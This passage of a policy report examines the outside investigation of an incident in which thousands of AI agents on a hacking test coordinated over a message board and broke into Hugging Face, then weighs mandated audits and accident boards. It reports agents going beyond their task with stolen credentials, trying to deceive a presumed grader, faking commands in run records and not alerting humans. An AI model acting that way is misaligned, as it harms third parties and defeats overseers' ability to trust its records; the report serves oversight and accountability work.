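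The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how their reasoning developed, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last one. Three questions from METR's proposal were missing:

- Was the incident part of a broader pattern?
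- Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances?
- How had the behaviour arisen in training?

The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's own inquiry or its repairs. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later, so they could say little about the warnings of May and June. Their report says only that OpenAI "gave approval" for the restart of 7 July, the decision that Senator Hawley and others most want explained.

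METR took no payment, which is its standard policy. But it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which the investigators estimated was worth roughly $400,000.

### What the investigators could see

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. When the investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July, OpenAI gave them about 80 run records it had selected and some 150,000 entries from the message board the agents had used to communicate. After the investigators asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 run records and the board's full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. Most entries were fragments of files, so there were far fewer actual messages. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

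OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. Before that visit, they asked for a broader set of records to check whether they had seen all the relevant activity. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set because assembling the rest would have taken much longer.

The investigators then found a way to measure what they were missing. They drew a random sample of messages from the board, picked out the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the agent that had written each one. Only three of the authors were among their 285 or so run records:

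3 ÷ 15 = 20%

OpenAI searched more carefully and found six of the 15, or 40%. It then repeated the search with about 300 messages and estimated the true share at roughly 30%. The investigators had therefore been studying less than a third of the attack for two visits, and they listed this as a limitation in their second draft.

OpenAI responded by inviting them back again, on 15 and 16 August, and giving them 1,196 run records. These came from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They partly overlapped with the first set and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators tried to trace another 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more, but could not trace the last one.

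This is the most impressive part of their method because it replaced a vague worry about missing evidence with a figure that OpenAI could check and had to respond to. However, the sample came from the main message board, and the search for run records looked for the same board, so both would miss an agent that took part without using it. The investigators found some communication elsewhere but judged it a small minority.

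They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how OpenAI had assembled the records, but not about managers' decisions.

The outside investigators could not run the internal research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers had no access either. This is a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevented the investigators from using resampling, the technique that overturned Anthropic's first explanation of its intrusions. Their account of the agents' motives therefore relies heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which Anthropic has learned to treat carefully as evidence.

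Many of the records ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so nobody could have read every record in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records.

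The analysing agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, under the harmless-sounding label "isolated diagnostics". One analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first had, if anything, been too severe. Wijk and colleagues noticed no outright lying by the model but say they might have missed it.

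*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had recommended that developers decide in advance what information to keep and to give investigators on request. OpenAI had made no such preparation that helped in this investigation. The investigators spent much of August negotiating over records they could have received on the first day under a standing rule.

### What they found

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym hacking test on 7 July, intending each to work alone. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had found the message board and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

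Within three hours of the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help other agents.

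The report's most surprising finding is its account of the agents' motive. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the flaw that the agent is supposed to exploit cannot yield the hidden data. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint report, that within four hours the agents had a universal cheat, a way to calculate the answer to any task. But they had read the published paper on the test and inferred that a grader would read their run records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.

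OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the answers they had calculated. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. They broke into Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the check worked.

To test this explanation, the investigators had their analysing agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

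| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| General exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the analysis listed the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely.

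In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack went beyond the assigned task, but this seldom stopped them. One agent refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it amounted to social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). A more typical agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

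### Where the accounts agree and differ

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The two reports name the same models and give much the same order of events. For example, both date an agent's first command on Hugging Face's servers to about 16:00 UTC on 11 July.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its report, and the investigators relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the intrusion. The investigators worked out the times of individual actions themselves, but checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also read the investigators' drafts, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

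The differences are more informative.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim of the attack | Learning how the supposed grader worked | Finding solutions to the tasks |
| Tampering with run records | At least 96 contain faked commands or results | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see |
| Impossible tasks | 30–40%, an estimate by the test's creators | No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22% |
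| Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July | Two | 14 |
| Origin of the behaviour in training | Outside the agreed scope | Probing of infrastructure, and serious unauthorized communication, increased during training |

The investigators have the better explanation of the agents' motive. An agent that could already calculate its answer had little need to steal one, so its continued interest in Hugging Face makes more sense if it was trying to make the answer look legitimate. The disagreement is smaller than it may seem, though, because 89 of the 100 agents also showed interest in solutions or other attempts. The motive matters for the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would deter an agent looking for answers but not one trying to deceive a grader. Removing the impossible tasks would address the situation that led to both.

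The dispute about tampering affects every later investigation, because run records are the main evidence. The investigators found that some agents could make it appear that they had run a different command from the one they actually ran. They found only small, obvious trials of this, in about 7% of the records. OpenAI's statement may be compatible with this finding, because the stored record accurately kept both the false result that the agent's tools had returned and the steps the agent took to set up the trick. OpenAI could therefore say that nobody had altered the log itself. But someone who read only the later part of such a record could be misled, and the investigators caution that they might have missed a more sophisticated fake.

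The reports may also disagree about how many tasks were impossible. The test's creators put the number at about 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks, but OpenAI's models had failed to produce a correct answer to only 198. OpenAI was not checking how agents obtained the data, so some of the "correct" answers may have come from successful cheating. If so, OpenAI's count of unsolved tasks understates the number that were impossible. Both reports agree that impossible tasks helped to cause the incident, and OpenAI adds that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198.

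The outside investigators supplied the number of agents, most of the detail about how the agents organized themselves, and the evidence that almost none of them considered telling a human. The investigators also quoted the agents directly. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially no verbatim reasoning from its models or its employees. Readers of that report have to rely on OpenAI's summary of what the agents were doing.

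Only OpenAI described the missed warnings, and only OpenAI answered the question about training that its agreement had kept the investigators from examining. It was fairly self-critical, finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings and for communicating through improvised channels.

The investigators also did not examine OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public product's instructions and controls. Both claims may be true, but METR's and Redwood's names on the joint report are not evidence for them, because the terms of the investigation excluded safeguards and repairs.

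### Hugging Face's evidence and its request for the records

Hugging Face did its own investigation of the intrusion before the outside investigators reached OpenAI. Its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026), reported on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the intrusion from start to finish. A longer technical timeline followed on 28 July, according to Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which calls the timeline extremely detailed.

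As Schneier quotes it, the timeline covers about 17,600 actions, which the company grouped into some 6,280 clusters, from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. That averages nearly three actions a minute. The public can use the timeline to check what happened to Hugging Face without relying on OpenAI's run records.

Investigators with access to the developer's records can also see things that a victim cannot. Hugging Face's account refers to "the agent", as if it had faced a single attacker. From OpenAI's records, the investigators could distinguish about 700 agents, identify which ones coordinated the others and read their reasons for joining.

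Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted everyone to be able to do such work. He said on 25 July that he had met OpenAI's executives and asked for several remedies, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. One was the release of the agents' records "so the entire research community can study what happened", as The Next Web quotes him. Another was $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), he says he had asked for redacted records and did not understand why developers were not already analysing such logs routinely.

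The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to print 30 in the public version, released on 26 August, and they had to paraphrase or drop the rest.

OpenAI has good reasons not to publish all the records, because they contain working attack methods, other people's credentials and private data copied from Hugging Face, and details of how OpenAI trains its models. But these reasons do not apply equally to every record, and they are weaker grounds for refusing supervised access to more researchers. A second team could check the labels that the first team had no time to verify, or repeat the analysis with another company's model. Until someone does, the findings on motive depend on a single hurried reading, done mostly by a model from the family under investigation.

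### How independent the investigation was

The arrangement does poorly on appointment because OpenAI chose the investigators, the period and the limits of the inquiry. OpenAI accepted six questions close to the ones METR had already published, which is better than writing them all itself, but the questions most likely to embarrass it were omitted.

Payment is a smaller problem. OpenAI let the investigators use its models for free, but this was a tool for the work and had no value to them afterwards. METR still depends on developers in a subtler way, because it cannot study the most advanced models unless they give it access. The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They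 deserve credit for admitting this pressure, but independence is supposed to remove it.

The investigators gained considerably more control of the evidence over the three visits. By the end, they had a nearly complete set of records on the agents' part in the attack, and they had verified its completeness for themselves. They had almost no evidence about the conduct of managers. They never had the right to search OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI was free to decline when they asked for broader data on 3 August. It later chose to supply most of what they wanted.

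OpenAI kept the most control over publication. The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It removed many quotations, as well as information about how long the agents ran and how the internal model was trained. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators submitted their last full draft on 19 August and had to wait until 24 August for the final redactions, so OpenAI could also delay the report.

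The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. If the company had insisted on hiding a crucial finding, the investigators could have changed that statement to warn readers that something was missing. This protection is clever and easy to copy, but readers must still trust the investigators' judgment of what was important.

The agreement evidently left the investigators free to give their opinions afterwards. Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of them called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

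A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US board that investigates air crashes, and wanted the law to require this if developers refused. The criticism is fair about publication, but it undervalues the evidence, since no regulator or committee is publicly known to have read close to 1,300 complete run records from the incident. The joint report deserves considerable trust on what the agents did, but it is little help in judging whether OpenAI was careless.

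### When the outside firm helped to run the test

Anthropic's first three intrusions pose a different problem, because the outside firm, Irregular, had built the tests that failed. Irregular is a separate company from Anthropic, but if it investigated these incidents, it would be examining its own work.

METR's agreement with Anthropic was better than its agreement with OpenAI in one important respect: it did not limit METR to the period of the known incidents. Anthropic's fourth intrusion predated the other three and came to light while staff were gathering records for METR. Under a limit like OpenAI's, nobody would have needed to collect those records. METR had not yet reported anything, so expecting an outside review was apparently enough to make the company look again.

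An invitation from Anthropic gives METR access only to Anthropic's files. If Irregular refused to supply its own messages or let its staff talk, METR could not compel it. A developer that hires a testing firm could avoid this problem by requiring the firm, in their contract, to cooperate with incident investigators.

Much less is public about the other developers. Axios reports that Meta, like Anthropic, admitted in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Public accounts of Meta's case give too little detail to tell whether anyone outside the company has examined it. Google's intrusions happened during another organization's test run, so an investigator would face the same difficulty as with Irregular and would need evidence from both organizations.

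The basic weakness of investigation by invitation is that a company that says little and invites nobody gives its critics less to quote. OpenAI opened its records, so the public learned more about it than about other developers, and it received a good deal of criticism as a result.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. The Australian parliamentary committee later recommended a similar arrangement for all the leading developers.

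An evaluator embedded at the developer could avoid some of the practical problems of the August investigation. METR and Redwood arrived 16 days after the attack ended, when OpenAI had already locked away the main model, and then lost time learning which records existed. An evaluator already working inside OpenAI could have followed the 5 July security investigation as it happened and asked why the tests were about to restart, and might have objected before Hugging Face was harmed.

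The same closeness brings risks. Evaluators who share an office and daily problems with a developer's staff may come to see its decisions as the staff do. They may also help design safeguards that later fail, which would put them in Irregular's position. In that case, a separate team should investigate a serious incident, with the embedded evaluators as witnesses.

The pledges are voluntary, and a promise to embed evaluators does not settle who controls their work. Three terms would matter most for testing incidents. Evaluators would need access to models that the company uses only internally, since one of those led the attack on Hugging Face. They would need permission to report an incident to the victim or a public authority without the developer's consent. And the developer should not be able to end the placement because it disliked a finding. If it could, an embedded evaluator would have,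 throughout the placement, the same reason to soften a report that the investigators described in their footnote.

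## Audits required by law

A developer can refuse to let anyone in as long as access depends on its invitation. Illinois removed that choice in July 2026 by becoming the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In September, California passed two laws about who may do such audits, and six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. But the Illinois audits don't start until 2028, and none of these arrangements was designed to reconstruct a particular incident.

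### What an audit can show

An audit checks a developer's practices against a standard, such as a rule that alarms must reach someone with authority to act on them. The auditor normally reads only a sample of the company's records, so they can easily miss a rare event.

Suppose a developer's monitoring raised 1,000 alarms in a year, five of them about escaping agents, and an auditor read 50 chosen at random (all invented figures). The chance of missing all five would be about:

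0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

A sensible auditor would start with the alarms that looked most serious in the files. The alarm of 27 June might not have been among them, because OpenAI's responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation that they thought could continue.

An annual audit can also come at the wrong time. Only 64 days passed between the first known escape attempt by OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face. An audit that ended in April would have found none of the warnings, and one that began in August would have come too late.

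Audits are better at finding lasting weaknesses. Anthropic's monitoring largely missed tests in outside firms' environments, and its earliest known intrusion dates from January. An auditor who asked for a list of all test environments, and which of them Anthropic monitored, would probably have found the gap without knowing of any intrusion. An auditor can also check afterwards that the promised repairs exist and work, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to do at OpenAI.

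An audit might even partly explain the restart of 7 July, if the standard required a named manager to approve every restart in writing. The auditor would then ask for the approval and record a finding if there was none.

### Illinois SB 315

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Covered developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with Section 10 of the Act. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

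Section 10 requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The Act specifically mentions the risk that such a model will get around oversight. But each developer decides how strict its rules are, so it largely writes the standard for its own audit. An auditor could check whether OpenAI had kept a promise to halt all testing after an escape, but would have much less to check if OpenAI had promised only to take suitable measures. Developers also have a reason to keep their promises vague, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks.

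The framework concerns catastrophic risk, which the Act defines much as California law does. OpenAI could have argued that agents escaping from a hacking test posed no such risk, and before July an auditor might have accepted that argument.

The audit does not cover Section 15, which requires developers to report incidents to the state, so an auditor would not have to check whether a developer had reported an incident within 72 hours. But Section 10 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so the auditor would have to compare the developer's public assurances with its practice. California is asking a court to make the same comparison in its suit against OpenAI.

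The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to make employees and contractors follow the framework. This could have helped in Anthropic's case, because an auditor would have had reason to ask who at Anthropic was responsible for the tests that Irregular built, and might have discovered that the two firms had different ideas about the internet connection.

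The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them. State officials are entitled only to the redacted copy. But the Act exempts unredacted copies the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

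A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the work badly.

### California's two laws

California regulates auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had tried and failed to get outside audits into the earlier state laws.

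SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The enacted text includes an express provision that no developer has to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary framework.

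A developer might still want an audit because it could help in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI model, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The developer could use a favorable audit to argue that it had taken reasonable care, though a victim could use a critical one to show that the developer knew about a weakness.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor must give the audited company a report that states the limits of the work, including any material gaps in the evidence or access. METR and Redwood's drafts included a similar warning about their records from OpenAI, which was one of the most useful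 parts. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the audit report, so the public might never read such a warning.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that both laws were a first step towards audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system, and that a draft federal bill would make large developers retain government-licensed auditors.

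### The European Code and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice calls for qualified outsiders to evaluate its signatories' most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for an evaluator and not found one. These evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves, but they don't normally audit the company. They might have warned OpenAI that its models tended to look for ways out, but they would not have seen how its staff handled alarms.

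Outside evaluation creates its own risks, since Anthropic's first three intrusions and Google's began in tests that other organizations had built or run. A rule that brings in more outside testers could lead to more incidents unless someone also checks their test environments.

The White House accord of 29 September comes closest to addressing the problem. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the companies promised controls to monitor models during training and deployment and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, with an internal team to check these controls. CBS News reports that the companies also promised audits by an external firm and reviews by their boards. An auditor who applied these commitments as written would examine containment directly, regardless of whether an escape could kill 50 people.

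The auditors may start work before minimum standards exist, because the companies' deadline for hiring them is a month earlier than the deadline for setting those standards. The companies agreed to these dates at a meeting in December, and public accounts of the meeting do not name any firm that a company had appointed.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
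|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit or evaluation | Large developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody | Signatories, for most of their highest-risk models | The six signatories, by their own promise |
| Standard | The developer's own framework and the Act's disclosure rules | Standards the state has yet to identify | Recognized industry standards, where they exist | The Code's rules on evaluating systemic risk | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 |
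| Who may do it | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Organizations designated by the state | Registered auditors, from 2029 | Qualified outside evaluators | An external firm |
| Who pays | The developer | The assessed company, at market rates | Normally the audited company | Normally the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Not specified | Not specified, but the auditor must disclose gaps | Adequate access to the model and information | No public rule |
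| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The criteria for designation | The auditor's entry in the register | Summaries, where necessary | No public rule |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Loss of designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | None under the Code; fines for breaking the AI Act | None |

### Access and expertise

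The value of an Illinois audit will depend heavily on what "all materials reasonably necessary" means. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings, and outside-the-box access covers material such as documentation, code and the results of internal tests.

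An auditor looking into containment mostly needs information such as run records, security alarms and the settings of the software server. These would have revealed far more about OpenAI's problems in May than conversations with the finished model. The Illinois wording probably covers all of them. It is less clear whether "materials" includes interviews with staff or permission to run an unreleased model. Without either, an auditor would struggle to find out why an alarm had gone unanswered or why a model kept escaping.

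A developer may also forbid the auditor to copy records or take notes, and require all reading to be done on its premises. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood and colleagues, 2025) treats information security as a real risk of giving reviewers access, so some restrictions are reasonable. But METR and Redwood could only review 1,300 long records of runs by giving most of the reading to AI agents. A ban on copying could make that impossible unless the developer supplied the computers, the model and permission to use them.

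Miles Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* for comparing how rigorous audits are. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A yearly visit under the Illinois Act would probably be near the lower end. It may be enough to find an unmonitored test environment, but it would not rule out that a developer had left its worst incidents off the list.

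Qualified auditors are also scarce. MultiState calculates that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm could meet that condition by hiring a few specialists, who would otherwise work for developers, safety institutes or nonprofits such as METR.

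The profession also lacks settled standards. The California Chamber of Commerce raised this objection to AB 1405 at a hearing in July 2025, according to a machine-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). The objection is fair, since two competent auditors could now disagree about whether a test environment is adequately sealed. But financial auditors also lacked today's standards when companies first hired them, and auditors are unlikely to develop good standards without doing audits.

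Registration fees could keep small auditors out. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records a state estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, and the law allows fees that cover the reasonable cost. If 50 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a nonprofit that refuses developers' money.

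### When the audited company pays

Illinois and SB 813 both forbid payments that depend on the auditor's conclusions, but an auditor with a fixed fee still wants to be hired again the next year. The pressure to please clients may be worse in AI than in accounting, where an auditor has thousands of possible clients. Perhaps a dozen developers will meet the Illinois thresholds in 2028, so a specialist firm that offended one of them could lose a large part of its income.

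The financial auditor Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. It approved accounts that concealed much of Enron's debt, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, banned those auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made the partner in charge step aside after five years. It also moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors, though the company still pays the auditor. The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined in 2023, although they deliberately choose many of the riskier ones.

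The AI laws adopt only some of these protections. AB 1405 forbids auditors to evaluate their own work, which would stop Irregular from auditing tests that it had built. A developer's former employee must wait 12 months before auditing something they worked on there. An earlier version of the bill also made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited, but the final law bans them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Illinois bans financial interests between the auditor and the developer, but its law doesn't specify whether a consulting contract counts as one.

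Neither state plans routine inspections of auditors' work. California will investigate complaints, but an outsider who cannot read the audit report will seldom know of anything to complain about. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) describes a "giant loophole" in the White House accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

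Reformers have proposed several remedies, all of which have been used in other industries. One is to make companies change auditors regularly. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which does not let the same firm audit a large online platform for more than ten years in a row. An auditor that will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it. But every new auditor has to learn how the developer works, and METR and Redwood needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of records about one attack. There may also be only two or three other qualified firms to rotate to.

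A public body could choose the auditor instead. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a test of this in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hire their own pollution auditors. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

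This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but a second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney much more easily than it can recheck a judgement about containment. Developers would also object to giving their secrets to a firm they had not chosen. The public body would need to be independent too, which is a problem while the federal officials in charge of AI safety are also responsible for promoting the industry. The draft federal bill avoids the dispute over who chooses the auditor by having the government license auditors and letting developers choose among them, but that keeps most of the conflict of interest.

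Liability would give auditors a reason to be careful. American investors can already sue an auditor over false accounts in the documents for a new share offering. A hacked company would find it harder to sue an AI auditor in California, whose Supreme Court held in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) that auditors generally owe a duty of care in negligence only to their clients. Legislators could change that, but auditors who risked a claim over a billion-dollar cyberattack might refuse the work or qualify their reports so heavily that nobody could rely on them.

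Assigning auditors to developers would address the conflict of interest most directly. As a modest start, Illinois could let the developer propose three qualified auditors and have the attorney general pick one. The auditor would still not be fully independent, but the developer could no longer promise it next year's contract.

### Audits after an incident

None of the five arrangements in the table requires an extra audit when something goes wrong. If an agent broke into another company in February, the Illinois auditor might not look at the case until the following winter. The EU Code calls for signatories to reassess their frameworks when a serious incident or near miss suggests that the rules are not working, but they do this themselves.

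The payment-card industry has a stricter system. After a theft of card data, the card companies can require the affected shop or bank to hire a forensic investigator from an approved list. The investigator reports to the card companies as well as the client, and normally cannot be the firm that does the client's routine security checks. One of the two investigations that Target ran after its breach was of this type.

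Legislators could add a similar rule to the Illinois Act. After a confirmed intrusion into someone else's system, the developer would have to preserve its run records and bring in a different auditor within days. The change matters because the regular auditor may have approved the controls that failed, as PwC had at Facebook.

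## Accident-investigation boards and protected evidence

An accident-investigation board's only job is to find out why an accident happened. It doesn't punish anyone and, unlike a regular auditor, it has never approved the controls that failed. The best known is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. No country is known to have a comparable board for AI. The United States had one for computer intrusions, but the Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025.

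### How the NTSB investigates

Federal rules require an aircraft's operator to notify the NTSB immediately of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if nobody is hurt. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* puts the caseload at about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* counts fewer than 100 investigators, so most cases get only a limited investigation.

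The operator must preserve the wreckage and the relevant records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Until then, the operator may move the wreckage only to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage. Investigators can inspect property, copy records, test parts and subpoena documents and witnesses. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen organizations, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*. By comparison, OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack.

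The NTSB also makes the manufacturer a *party* to the investigation, because the company that built an aircraft knows it best. Boeing became a party after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024. The NTSB's *The Party System* explains the conditions. A party may send technical experts but no lawyers, and its experts report to the NTSB. The parties check the investigators' factual reports for accuracy, and the NTSB puts the reports in a public file. The parties take no part in the analysis, but they may propose a cause and recommendations, which go into the same file. When Boeing gave journalists unpublished details in June 2024, the NTSB cut off the company's access to investigative information.

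A manufacturer still has an interest in steering the inquiry away from its own mistakes. The research institute RAND found that such conflicts "may, in some instances, threaten the integrity" of an investigation, as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board*. In *Safety in the Skies*, RAND recommended ways to strengthen the party system. It wanted the NTSB to rely less on the parties' experts.

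The board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, make the final judgement. They vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024), usually 12 to 24 months after the accident. In the Boeing case, the board found in June 2025 that factory workers had left out four bolts, and blamed Boeing for failing to give them adequate training, guidance and oversight. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not let them trace a technical failure to management failures in this way.

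A board may also have to blame the government. After an American Airlines jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. The NTSB found that the FAA had let helicopters fly close to the airport with no safeguards to separate them from planes (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*). According to the magazine Airways, Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that the board could examine regulators as well as companies.

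The last step in an investigation is to recommend changes, which the NTSB cannot enforce. WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026) reports that the board has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots the position of nearby traffic. A Senate bill to require the equipment fell one vote short in the House, which passed its own bill in April 2026. The two chambers were still negotiating in October, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026). An AI board with the same powers could explain a break-in within a year, but developers could ignore its recommendations for years.

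### Keeping the board's conclusions out of court

Under federal law, nobody may use any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident it describes. In its regulations, the NTSB interprets this ban as covering the board's own report, with its conclusions and probable cause, but not the factual reports that its investigators put in the public file. A passenger suing Boeing could therefore use the investigators' evidence about the missing bolts, but could not show the jury that the board had blamed Boeing's oversight.

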